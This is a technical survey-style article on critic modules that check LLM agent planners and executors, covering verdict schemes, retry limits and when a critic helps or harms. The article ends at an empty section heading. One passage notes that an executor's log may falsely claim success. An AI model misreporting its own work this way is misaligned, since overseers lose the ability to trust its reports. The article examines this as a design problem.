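# Critic modules that supervise language-model planners and executors

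## How work is divided between planner, executor and critic

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. The actions may be calls to software tools, edits to code or movements of a robot. Many agents divide this work among modules. A planner breaks the task into goals or steps, and an executor turns each step into actions. Some designs add a critic, a separate model or a separate call to the same model, which judges the plan or its execution and returns a verdict, often with advice. The critic does not carry out any of the task itself. Developers add one because agents on long tasks often make a mistake early and continue without correcting it, and a critic might catch the mistake while it is still easy to fix. But critics make mistakes too, and a critic that interrupts sound work can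 cause the agent to fail a task it would have finished alone.

### A household task and three verdicts

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on household tasks in simulated houses. For example, an agent may be told to put the laptop and a mug of pens on the bedroom desk, bring a cup of coffee and switch on the desk lamp. People steering the robot typically need more than 500 steps for such a task, and agents often need more than 2,000. Each task is scored against a checklist of end conditions. The success rate counts only tasks that meet every condition, while goal completion measures the share of conditions met.

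A planner for this task may have two levels. The high level lists the goals (laptop on desk, mug on desk, coffee brought, lamp on) and records which goals must wait for others. The low level breaks one goal into sub-goals: find the mug, pick it up, carry it to the bedroom, set it on the desk. The executor then converts "find the mug" into camera rotations and short moves across the floor.

The critic checks the plan, the camera image and the latest action, then returns one of three verdicts, named here as in HoloMind, an agent built by Zhu and colleagues. *Pass* means that work should proceed as planned. If the gripper holds the mug, for example, the robot sets off for the bedroom. *Refine* means that the current module should correct its work locally and leave the plan alone. If the mug is half out of view, the robot should turn a little before it reaches. Some systems have only a plain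 retry instead. *Replan* returns control to a planner, which revises the remaining plan. This is needed if the mug is not in the kitchen and the remaining sub-goals start there. Escalation is the move from local correction to a higher module or a person. It makes sense when, for example, three turns of the camera have not revealed the mug, because a fourth probably won't either.

Other systems divide the work differently. In *C-World* (2026), an environment for agents that operate computers, the planner also acts as the critic and marks each sub-goal complete or pending after every step. In *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026), a supervisor assesses the execution and gives a reason, but the planner decides whether that reason calls for a new plan.

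### Mistakes a critic can make

A critic raises a false alarm when it objects to work that was done correctly. For example, if a mug is on the desk behind an open laptop and the critic cannot detect it, the robot may fetch a second mug. A missed failure occurs when the critic approves a task that is not finished, such as a coffee delivery when the coffee is still in the kitchen.

A critic can also correctly detect a failure but give bad advice. For example, it may detect that the desk is dark and instruct the executor to press the switch again, when the executor has been pressing the switch of the bedside lamp. A critic can also send the problem to the planner when it belongs to the executor, or the reverse. If the mug is in the living room and the plan says kitchen, repeated refine verdicts will only make the executor search the kitchen more carefully. If the robot merely needs to turn its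 camera, a replan verdict discards a sound plan, and the new one may be worse.

Records of real runs show both bad advice and fixes made at the wrong level. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 29 runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. The systems responded to the error in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed it. Typically the replan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so restoring an earlier state and retrying would repeat it. These counts don't measure how often such alarms work, because the sample contains only failed runs, and most runs in which an alarm led to a full repair would have succeeded.

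### Why long tasks are fragile

Suppose a task takes fifty steps, all of which must succeed, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of completing the task is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If a critic repairs half of the failed steps, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing the task rises to about 78%.

If the same critic also ruins 1% of the sound steps beyond repair, a step can end well in two ways. Either it was sound and the critic left it intact (0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801), or it failed and the critic repaired it (0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005).

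| Agent | Chance that one step ends well | Chance that all fifty do |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.99 | about 61% |
| Critic repairs half of the failed steps | 0.995 | about 78% |
| Same critic also spoils 1% of sound steps | 0.9851 | about 47% |

The agent would have done better alone. Sound steps outnumber failed ones by 99 to 1, so spoiling a small share of the sound steps outweighs repairing a large share of the failed ones. With these numbers, the critic breaks even when it spoils about one sound step in 200. Assuming that false alarms are fatal is harsh, since many only delay the agent. Paired trials measure the critic's effect on whole tasks, which is what matters in practice. The recovery rate is the share of otherwise failed tasks that the agent completes with the critic, and the disruption rate is the share of otherwise completed tasks that it fails with the critic.

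Real steps are not independent either, and success rates on long tasks can be higher or lower than independence would predict. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Part of the cause may be that earlier errors lead to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own mistakes, though reasoning before answering reduces this effect. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Independence would predict 33% on tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%.

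By contrast, GPT-5.5 did better on long chains than its single-step results would predict in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of dependent calls to web services. It passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which would imply about 35% on chains of twenty if failures were independent, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Some of that gap comes from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result. The rest is plausibly because a model that can handle the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later parts too.

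If one error leads to the next, catching it early helps more than the fifty-step calculation suggests. If failures are concentrated in a few hard steps, a critic that intervenes at every step will mostly be intervening in correct ones, which it may make worse.

### What critics judge and what they rely on

Some critics judge a plan before the executor acts on it, when there is nothing to undo, but they cannot yet detect problems that are discovered only during execution, such as a missing mug. Others check each step and can catch errors as they happen, but every check requires a model call and may raise a false alarm. A critic that judges the finished result has the most evidence and needs only one check, but by then the robot may already have done damage, such as spilling coffee on a laptop.

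The other, probably more important, distinction between critics is what they base their verdicts on. At one end are sound programs, which never accept a plan that is wrong under the rules they work from. Planning researchers write these rules in PDDL, a formal language that specifies the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. A validator such as VAL goes through a plan action by action, checking that each action's conditions hold and that the end state meets the goal.

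A failing test is good evidence of a fault, but a passing test is weaker evidence of correctness because the tests may not cover every fault. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites an audit of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench in which 31% of the patches counted as successful had passed only because the tests were too weak to verify them.

At the far end, the critic is a model giving its opinion. This is widely useful because it needs no rules and can assess inputs such as a photograph of a desk, but neither its approvals nor its rejections are guaranteed to be correct. A stronger model is also not necessarily better at critiquing itself. *The Horizon Gap* describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that a strong model makes fewer errors, but those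 that remain are deeper.

A critic helps least when it has no information that the executor lacked. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents 50 planning tasks in plain language, while a hidden PDDL model checked every action and ended the attempt if the action's preconditions did not hold. One agent had a critic, a second call to the same model that saw only the history of the run. That agent did no better than ReAct, the standard loop in which a single model alternates between reasoning and acting. The agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, so the history probably contained little that could have corrected them. The PDDL model only checked actions and gave no advice, so the trial does not show how much its advice would have helped the agents.

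### From execution monitoring to LLM-Modulo

Modules that monitor a plan's execution are much older than language models. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX1, a program that supervised a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS, a planning program, supplied the plan and a proof that it would work. PLANEX1 used the proof to derive the minimal facts that had to hold at each point in the plan for the rest to succeed. Before every action, it searched backwards from the end of the plan for a point whose facts a theorem prover could establish from the robot's current model of the world. If the facts for the end held, the task was complete. If those for an earlier point held, the robot took the next action from there, which could mean skipping steps or repeating one. If none held, STRIPS had to replan, but the new plan only needed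 to bring the robot back to some point on the old one.

Fikes traced an expected run in which the robot has to push three boxes together using a faulty map. It bumps into a box that isn't on the map, backs off and tries again. It finds the first two boxes already side by side and skips that push. Then a door that the map shows as open turns out to be shut, no set of facts holds, and a new plan takes the robot through two other doors. The verdicts were proofs about the map, so a wrong entry stayed there until the robot ran into it. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, gave a later planning system a general set of actions for repairing plans. Wilkins assumed that information about the world would arrive already in logical form, which set aside the hard problem of extracting it from sensors. Present-day models can read a camera image or an error log directly, but their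 verdicts are not proofs.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed combining the two. They argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Part of their evidence was an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the nodes of a graph so that no two neighbours matched, and then criticise its own answers. Self-criticism made the results worse, because the model rejected correct colourings it had found by luck and ended with a wrong one.

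LLM-Modulo uses a language model to generate candidate plans and external critics to evaluate them. Hard critics test correctness and must be sound. Soft critics assess style or preference and may be language models. A critic's feedback can be a bare "try again", identify one or all of the errors, or suggest a repair. A controller combines the feedback into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until all the hard critics accept the plan or the budget runs out. If the critics' rules are correct, the system never outputs an incorrect plan, but the model is not guaranteed to generate a correct one.

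Early results show that a critic's feedback can help, but that it depends on the planner proposing plausible plans. In Blocks World, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, feedback from VAL raised the share of solved tasks to 82% within 15 rounds. When the names of the actions and objects were disguised, the share was only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan for VAL to accept. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports the same limit in travel planning, where ten rounds of feedback raised GPT-4o's share of valid itineraries from 8.3% to only 23.9%. The critics in that study were also the benchmark's own scoring code, and few real tasks come with an equivalent.

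Later work has overturned the claim that language models cannot plan, and much of the claim that they cannot check plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocks World tasks from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside verifier. The prompt gave the conditions and effects of each action and told the model to check the plan one action at a time, in effect imitating a validator. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, gained nothing on the same puzzle. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 without tools, the best classical planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

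The case for sound checkers has held up better. Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed, because the output of a model that solves two-thirds of its tasks doesn't show which plans are wrong. But VAL needs a complete set of rules, and nobody has written one for tidying a study or repairing an unfamiliar program. For such tasks, the critic usually has to rely on any available tests and a model's judgment.

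## How pass, refine and replan verdicts are issued and carried out

A verdict has no effect until some part of the agent acts on it. A refine verdict needs a module that can make changes, and a replan verdict needs a rule for which planner takes over and what information about the failure it receives. In HoloMind, a language model decides case by case when to move from one verdict to the next. MobiAgent, a more recent robot system, uses fixed rules for these decisions.

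### HoloMind's planners, executor and critic

All of HoloMind's main modules use models that read both text and images. An instruction contains nine goals on average, which the high-level planner arranges in a directed acyclic graph. Arrows in the graph run from each goal to the goals that depend on it and never form a loop. The robot must fill the coffee mug before carrying it to the desk, so an arrow joins those two goals. No arrow joins the coffee goals to the lamp goal, so the robot can handle the coffee and the lamp in either order. The planner tries to keep dependencies few and favours goals that are close together, which reduces travel.

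The high-level planner rewrites each goal using a record of what has happened so far, then passes it to the low-level planner. For example, "put it on the desk" might become "put the blue mug from the kitchen counter on the bedroom desk". The low-level planner lists the objects whose positions it needs and looks them up in a map of the house, which stores each object's location, a text label and pictures from several angles. If the mug is not on the map, the planner adds sub-goals to search for it in likely places. Once it has enough information, it writes out the sub-goals in order. The executor translates each one into calls to a library of navigation and manipulation functions, which move the robot in turns of 30 degrees and steps of 5 centimetres.

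The critic receives the current observations and the internal states of the two planners and the executor. At every step it issues a verdict of pass, refine or replan, and it can also write a diagnosis that explains the suspected problem or suggests another action.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate escalation with a robot that must pick up an apple from a table. If the robot cannot see the apple, the critic first instructs the executor to turn. If the apple still does not appear, the critic sends the problem to the high-level planner, which reconsiders the task. This order makes sense because a turn takes very little time, whereas a new plan may send the robot to another room. But the paper does not specify how many turns the critic can request before it must escalate. The model decides each time, so only the benchmark's cap of 16,000 steps limits the number of turns.

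In another example, the executor tries to slice some bread and fails. The critic finds that the bread is not resting on a surface and recommends a correction, presumably to put it down first. The diagnosis matters more than the verdict here, because a refine verdict alone might have led the executor to try again from another angle, which would have failed for the same reason.

The critic saves cases like this in a pool that pairs each past failure with the fix that resolved it. When a familiar situation comes up, it retrieves the fix and applies it directly. It also copies successful fixes into a memory that the planners use and that persists across tasks. One rule in that memory is that objects must be on a flat surface before the robot manipulates them. This is right for slicing bread, but taken literally it would stop the robot from emptying a mug it is holding. Zhu and colleagues describe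 how fixes enter the memory, but not how to remove one that turns out to be wrong.

### MobiAgent's controller

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for wheeled robots with arms. Its critic, a language model, judges the work and makes a recommendation, but a simple program called the controller decides what happens next.

The planner issues one sub-task at a time, such as "pick up the can from the floor", and names the skill it requires. It also outlines the remaining steps, but the robot carries out only the current sub-task, and the planner outlines them again the next time it runs. Each skill has its own trained control network, which turns the instruction and camera images into short bursts of movement.

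After a fixed number of bursts, the critic receives the sub-task and camera images from now, one interval ago and two intervals ago. Its prompt also includes the gripper's opening width and the recent motion of the base and arm. The image sequence helps the critic distinguish an arm that is still approaching the can from one that is stuck. The critic returns a verdict, a recommendation and the cues that support them.

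The critic gives a verdict of *complete*, *incomplete* or *error*, and a recommendation of *next*, *retry* or *replan*. An error means a clearly wrong target or a lasting physical jam. Only four combinations of verdict and recommendation are allowed, and the controller handles them as follows.

| Verdict | Recommendation | Checks so far on this sub-task | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | next | any number | advance |
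| incomplete | retry | below the limit | retry |
| incomplete | retry | at or above the limit | replan |
| incomplete | replan | any number | replan |
| error | replan | any number | replan |

The system treats any other combination, such as complete with retry, as an error and replans, so such an answer cannot send the robot on to the next sub-task.

MobiAgent's version of the pass verdict is "advance", which also returns control to the planner. The planner then chooses the next sub-task based on the current scene. It receives the critic's past verdicts and cues, so after a replan verdict it has some evidence of what went wrong.

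In this example, the robot has stopped slightly too far from a can. Liu and colleagues do not give the retry limit, so it is assumed here to be three, with the current check counting toward it.

| Check | What the images show | Critic's answer | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm is moving towards the can | incomplete, retry | retry, because 1 is below 3 |
| 2 | The gripper has closed just short of the can | incomplete, retry | retry, because 2 is below 3 |
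| 3 | The gripper has closed short of it again | incomplete, retry | replan, because the count has reached 3 |

The planner now has the current images and a record that the gripper twice fell short, so it can instruct the robot to move closer and then pick up the can. Liu and colleagues show a real recovery of this type, in which the robot corrects its base position before trying the grasp again. If the critic had detected the problem at the second check, it could have recommended a replan immediately and saved an attempt. The limit is for cases where the critic keeps recommending retries that don't work.

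Nothing had gone wrong at the first check, but it still counted towards the limit. MobiAgent has no separate verdict for work that is unfinished but going well, so a low limit could interrupt an action that is slow but sound. The damage would probably be small, because the planner can issue the same sub-task again. But that would require another planner call and use up one of the agent's replans, which were limited to three per run in Liu and colleagues' tests.

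### Why the critic defaults to "incomplete"

MobiAgent prompts its critic to return "complete" only on positive evidence, and "incomplete" when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, an open gripper does not prove that a can is in the bin, and a can no longer in view may have rolled away.

After a false alarm, the robot usually continues for another few bursts before the critic checks again, whereas after a missed failure, every later sub-task starts from the false premise that the failed one succeeded. Liu and colleagues report that their critic misses failures less often than it raises false alarms, but that the missed failures do much more harm. In one case, the critic approved an approach that had ended out of reach, and the robot then grasped repeatedly at nothing.

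This argument depends on the assumption that repeating a finished action is harmless, which is often true. But in one of the test tasks, turning on a radio, a second press may turn the radio off again if the first press worked and the critic cannot detect any change. The critic is prompted to look for visible evidence that a control has changed state, such as an indicator light, which helps only if the radio has one and the camera can see it.

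The critic is also prompted to mark a failed pick as incomplete rather than as an error. An error would force a replan, whereas an incomplete pick can be tried again. This seems sensible for grasping, where the same skill may succeed on the second attempt.

### Retry is narrower than refine

HoloMind's refine verdict can change the viewpoint or the action's parameters, and the critic can explain what to do differently. MobiAgent's retry continues the same skill with the same instruction from the robot's current position. The control network may produce a different movement because the camera images have changed, but the critic's cues go only to the planner.

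So MobiAgent would have to replan to turn and look for the apple. Its replans can be very small, such as a short move before another grasp, while a replan in HoloMind may reopen the whole list of goals, so comparing how often the two agents replan is misleading. MobiAgent's use of replans for such small changes also helps explain why it depends so heavily on them. When Liu and colleagues restricted it to local retries, its mean success rate fell from 65% to 40%.

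### A strict order of escalation

The critics in both robot systems can send a problem to a planner without first trying a local correction. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu, 2026) proposes a framework, Graph Harness, that forbids this. The paper describes the design but reports no experiments. Graph Harness treats a plan as a fixed graph of steps and allows three kinds of repair, always in the same order.

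A *retry* repeats the step unchanged, which suits a brief network fault. A *patch* changes the step's settings but not the plan, which suits a rejected login or an output in the wrong format. Patch is the closest equivalent to HoloMind's refine. A *replan* produces a new version of the whole graph, which may be necessary if the planner left out a dependency between steps.

The program records whether each step is untouched, retried or patched. It rejects requests to patch a step before retrying it or to replan before patching every failed step. A language model can diagnose the failure and recommend a repair, but the program enforces this order.

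Hu wants to prevent agents from retrying a failing approach forever or abandoning a good plan because of a temporary fault. In a survey of 70 open-source agent projects, Hu found that those built on a simple loop commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts. The survey relied on subjective readings of code and bug reports, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

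Graph Harness also limits the time and number of retries for each step, which together cap how long a plan can run. With ten steps, two minutes per attempt and two retries per step, Hu's formula gives a maximum of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 minutes, plus any time spent waiting for human approval. This maximum applies to one version of the plan, so a working system would also need to limit the number of replans.

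The strict order of retrying, patching and then replanning wastes the most effort when the plan was wrong from the start. In Hu's example, a software agent has two alternative fixes for a bug and only one can work, but the planner mistakenly requires both to succeed. The agent retries the fix that cannot work, then patches it, and only then asks for a new plan. Such cases may be common, since retrying would only have repeated the fault in more than half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated.

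Hu's definition partly solves the problem, because an error that no patch can fix counts as exhausting the patch level. But the rule that enforces the order still blocks a replan until the program has marked the step as patched, so anyone building the system would have to resolve this conflict.

A strict order makes most sense when faults are usually temporary and the critic's diagnoses are unreliable. If the critic can reliably recognise a bad plan, the order only delays the right response. MobiAgent's rule seems a better compromise for most agents because the critic can request a replan at any time, and the limit forces one if the critic never does.

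### Separate critics for plans and actions

*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the critic's work among three modules. Its agent operates desktop programs like Word and Excel, often from an unusual starting point, such as a half-finished task or an open pop-up window. The planner uses the user's request, the subtitles of a tutorial video and a screenshot to write a list of steps.

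The Planner-Critic reviews this list before the agent acts. It marks the plan as correct or incorrect and classifies any error as wrong, missing or redundant steps. It then writes a corrected plan and gives its reasons. In one example, the user wants a whole Word document in two columns, and the Planner-Critic adds a step to select all the text first. Word normally applies columns to the whole of an undivided document even when nothing is selected, so the Planner-Critic probably rejected a correct plan, though the extra step was harmless.

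The second module, Step-Check, compares each step with the current screen just before the agent carries it out. It can let the step go ahead, change it, add steps or skip it. Confusingly, one of its labels for skipping a step is "Pass". The check matters because many computer controls are toggles, so clicking on a menu that is already open will close it. When the screenshot is not clear enough to decide, another module crops it to the relevant area and Step-Check tries again.

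After each action, the Actor-Critic compares the screenshots from before and after. If the action failed, it finds the relevant button or field and writes a new action, with at most three corrections. If none of them works, the agent moves on to the next step. No verdict sends the problem back to the planner. Step-Check may still detect that something is missing and add a step, but no module re-evaluates the plan as a whole.

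Dividing the work lets each critic look for one kind of mistake using suitable evidence, but the critics are poorly connected. If the Actor-Critic cannot find a button because the plan has led to the wrong window, it can only try other clicks. HoloMind's single critic has to check for more kinds of mistake in each judgment, but it can send such a problem to the planner.

### How often to check

HoloMind's critic runs at every step, MobiAgent's after a set number of movements, and WorldGUI's before and after an action. When Zhao and colleagues timed their agent on a Windows settings task, its three critics took 77 of the 130 seconds. Some of that time saved work, because on the last step only Step-Check ran and the agent took no further action.

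In MobiAgent's successful runs on four simulated tasks, calls to the planner and critic took about half of the total time. The runs lasted nearly three times as long as those of a competing system that made no such calls. Liu and colleagues suggest running the checks while the robot continues to move. This would avoid much of the delay, but the robot might do something irreversible before the verdict arrived. Frequent checks are more worthwhile just before actions that are hard to undo than during a long drive down an empty corridor.

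### What evidence to show the critic

A critic that relies on the executor's account may repeat the executor's mistakes. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), the critic receives the user's goal and a log containing the executor's reflections, actions and tool call results. The tool results can contradict a false claim of success, but the reflections may make the claim more convincing.

The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) can gather its own evidence. It runs as an agent in a copy of the environment and can take as many steps as it needs to inspect the application's live state, but it has instructions not to change anything. It must then assess whether the work meets the requirements, whether the executor's claims are true and whether anything blocks progress. This should help most when the executor has misread the situation, because the critic can find facts that are missing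 from the history. However, a single check may become a small task in itself.

Even fairly reliable checks leave considerable doubt over a long plan. If each approved step has a 95% chance of being correct, and mistakes are independent, the chance that ten approved steps are all correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Hu uses this calculation to argue for writing checks in code wherever possible, especially for steps with serious consequences.

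Designers must also decide how much of the critic's evidence to give the executor. Graph Harness withholds the history of failures from the executor and passes on lessons only through a new plan. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones, which gives some support to this approach. But an executor that knows nothing of a failed attempt may repeat it. A short instruction about what to do differently is probably better than either the full history or no information.

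### Who holds the retry budget

MobiAgent's prompts instruct the planner to leave retry budgets to the controller, and the critic to leave deadlocks to the controller. In HoloMind, the critic itself decides when local correction has failed. *C-World* stops a run after a maximum number of turns or after repeated inaction.

A counter in code will always stop the agent, but it does not measure whether the attempts are making progress. A model can sometimes detect progress, but it may keep generating reasons to continue. The two work well together if the model can stop the agent early and the counter sets the maximum number of attempts. Hu adds that this limit should depend on the action. An agent can safely read a file five times, but it should not send the same payment twice just because a confirmation was slow to appear.

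When the limit is reached, MobiAgent requests a new plan, while WorldGUI's agent moves on with the step unfinished. The critic in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* stops once the robot has made a reasonable effort and cannot proceed, and reports the cause. Stopping and reporting is often the best option when progress depends on a person, for example to unlock a door.

### Whether the critic may edit or only advise

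HoloMind's critic mostly advises, and the planners and executor make the changes. WorldGUI's critics rewrite the plan or the action themselves. When the critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* finds a problem, it writes a corrected next step in code, and the agent receives an instruction to read the critique and run that step. This is formally advice, but it has the same effect as an edit if the agent follows it.

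When a critic makes corrections by editing, they always take effect, even if they are mistaken. If it only gives advice, the executor can reject a false alarm but can also ignore a sound warning. The executor should therefore make the final decision when it has better information than the critic. The case for letting the critic overrule the executor is stronger when the critic has inspected the live application.

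In *LLM-Cave* (2025), a test of reasoning in a grid-based game, the critic reviews each action the planner proposes and can override it, depending on a threshold that the designers set at 0.7. Raising the threshold makes the critic overrule the planner more often, while lowering it makes the critic intervene only when it strongly disagrees. Designers could use a similar setting to give the critic more power over dangerous actions than over routine ones.

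## Theory of when to intervene and when to replan

Designers picked MobiAgent's retry limit and the threshold of 0.7 in *LLM-Cave*. Theory cannot supply such numbers without measurements, but it identifies what to measure. The simplest result concerns whether an agent should have a critic at all, and others concern how much of a damaged plan to change and when to stop repairing it.

### When a critic raises the success rate

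Suppose an agent attempts the same N tasks twice, once alone and once with a critic. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without the critic** | A (still fails) | C (recovered) |
| **Succeeds without the critic** | B (disrupted) | D (still succeeds) |

The critic makes a difference only in groups B and C, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. The baseline failure rate p is (A + C)/N, the recovery rate r is C/(A + C), and the disruption rate d is B/(B + D). It follows that C/N = p·r and B/N = (1 − p)·d, which gives

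change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The critic helps when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > d/(r + d).

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, propose estimating the three rates in a small pilot before turning on a critic. Their pilot used 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a small model, Qwen-3-8B, as the agent. When the critic predicted failure, it could undo the latest action and let the agent try again. The agent alone failed 89.3% of the time, and the estimated rates were r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, which puts the threshold at 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.82. The agent's failure rate is above this threshold, so the critic should help, with an expected gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

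This critic spoiled more than half of the tasks that the agent would have completed, but it still raised the overall success rate because failures outnumbered successes by about eight to one. With the same r and d, an agent that fails only 43% of its tasks would see its success rate drop by about 27 percentage points (0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56 = −0.268).

That second calculation is hypothetical, because r and d change with the tasks. Qwen-3-8B does fail about 43% of the time on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. In one run of 100 questions, the critic recovered 7 of 42 failures and disrupted 11 of 58 successes, so r was 0.17, d was 0.19, and the agent lost 4 points instead of 27. The rates also differ between agents. In counts Vasudev and colleagues pooled from two benchmarks, r ranged from 0.12 to 0.25 and d from 0.15 to 0.35 across three models.

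A pilot also has to be large enough to estimate the rates precisely. When an agent rarely succeeds, the estimate of d rests on very few tasks. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks, in which the agent succeeded 16 times without the critic, and the critic turned 9 of those successes into failures and 16 failures into successes. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so the pilot was weak evidence on its own, although it pointed in the right direction.

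### Why better agents need safer critics

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same identity for any extra model call that revises an existing answer. The condition is equivalent to r > d × (1 − p)/p. For an agent that succeeds on 75% of tasks, the recovery rate must be more than three times the disruption rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the disruption rate, so a critic that spoils more than one in 19 of that agent's successes lowers its success rate even if it recovers every failure. A useful critic may therefore become harmful when a better model replaces the agent's old one, even if the critic's behaviour has not changed.

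An overall success rate does not show how many wrong answers a critic corrected or how many right answers it spoiled. Reitich reanalyses a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review corrected between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. These totals are compatible both with a reviewer that fixed nothing and with one that fixed every error, which a designer would want to treat very differently.

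*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated these flows by splitting a model's accuracy after self-correction into its chance of keeping a right answer and its chance of fixing a wrong one. Reitich adds that these rates are properties of the whole combination of models, instructions, inputs and tasks. When Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems while shown a worked solution from Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct answers. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 errors and spoiled 10 of 173 correct answers.

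The identity is true by arithmetic for the tasks in the table. It becomes a prediction only when someone applies the rates to new tasks. Reitich found that these predictions worked for new problems of the same kind, but that pooled rates could mislead when the mix of easy and hard problems changed.

### How the critic's accuracy enters

The condition contains no term for how accurate the critic is. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, supply the link by splitting each rate in two:

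- r = (chance that the critic detects a failure) × (chance that the correction then works)
- d = (chance of a false alarm) × (chance that responding to it ruins sound work)

The critic is a program that checks a model's chemical claims against reference databases and returns the correct value when a claim is wrong. Without it, 22% of the models' molecular formulas were wrong. The program caught 82% of these errors, and 97% of its corrections succeeded, so r, the fraction of errors caught and corrected, was about 0.80. That should leave 0.22 × (1 − r), or roughly 4.5%, of the formulas wrong, and the observed figure was 4%.

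Better detection does not help if the second factor is poor. For another chemical property, formation energy, the program caught only 19% of the errors. Polat and colleagues added a detector that flagged an answer when repeated attempts disagreed. Detection rose to about 95% wherever the program could extract a value, but accuracy did not improve. The new detector flagged most of one model's correct answers and could not provide a reference value, so only 46% of the redone answers were correct.

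False alarms matter more on long tasks because every check can produce one. Suppose a critic objects to 2% of sound steps, and one in ten of those objections ruins the task. On a fifty-step task that the agent would have completed alone, if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and the chance that a false alarm ruins the task is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time alone, the critic needs a recovery rate (the share of otherwise failed tasks it rescues) above 9 × 0.095, or about 86%, to break even. Such a critic would probably lower the agent's success rate on this task, even though it is right about 98% of sound steps.

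### Whether to act now or wait

The rates above are averages over whole tasks, but a critic has to decide whether to intervene at a particular moment. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to individual moments in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. Their intervention, a refresh, queries the environment again and shows the agent the current state. They ran ALFWorld tasks up to a chosen point, then continued from the same state with and without a refresh. Across 106 tasks in which the agent had just received outdated information, an immediate refresh rescued 17 and spoiled 10. When the information was correct, it rescued 2 and spoiled 6.

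To decide when to refresh, their system estimates the chance of success if the agent simply continues (call it u) and the chance if it refreshes now (v). It then computes

(1 − u)·v − λ·u·(1 − v).

The first term is high when continuing would probably fail and refreshing would probably work. The second is high in the opposite case, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, the expression reduces to v − u, so the system would refresh whenever that raised the predicted chance of success. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 2. If u is 0.6 and v is 0.7, the score is 0.4 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.08, and the agent continues even though refreshing would raise its predicted chance of success by ten percentage points. This makes sense when the predictions are rough and disrupting a run that would have succeeded is worse than failing to save one that would have failed.

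The system also checks separately whether the agent's information looks wrong, because an anomaly does not prove that a refresh would help. In 300 test runs, the system raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simpler detector that looked only for anomalies and intervened about as often reached 72.3%. Predicting whether an intervention will help is sound in principle, but this trial gives it little support because the one-point gap could easily be chance.

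Waiting is often better than intervening or replanning, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. If a critic had intervened at every error, about half of its interventions would have interrupted an agent that was about to recover.

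The recovery–disruption condition already allows for this, since p counts only tasks that fail in the end. But a designer who estimates p by counting errors instead of failed tasks will set it too high and intervene too readily. Waiting for the agent to recover is not always practical, however. Some recoveries took dozens of steps, and if an agent is about to send a payment for the wrong amount, the critic should intervene before it does. It is also hard to predict which errors will persist. Duan and colleagues' best predictor caught between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the agent's model, and they did not test whether acting on its predictions would help agents complete more tasks.

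### Repair, replan or abandon

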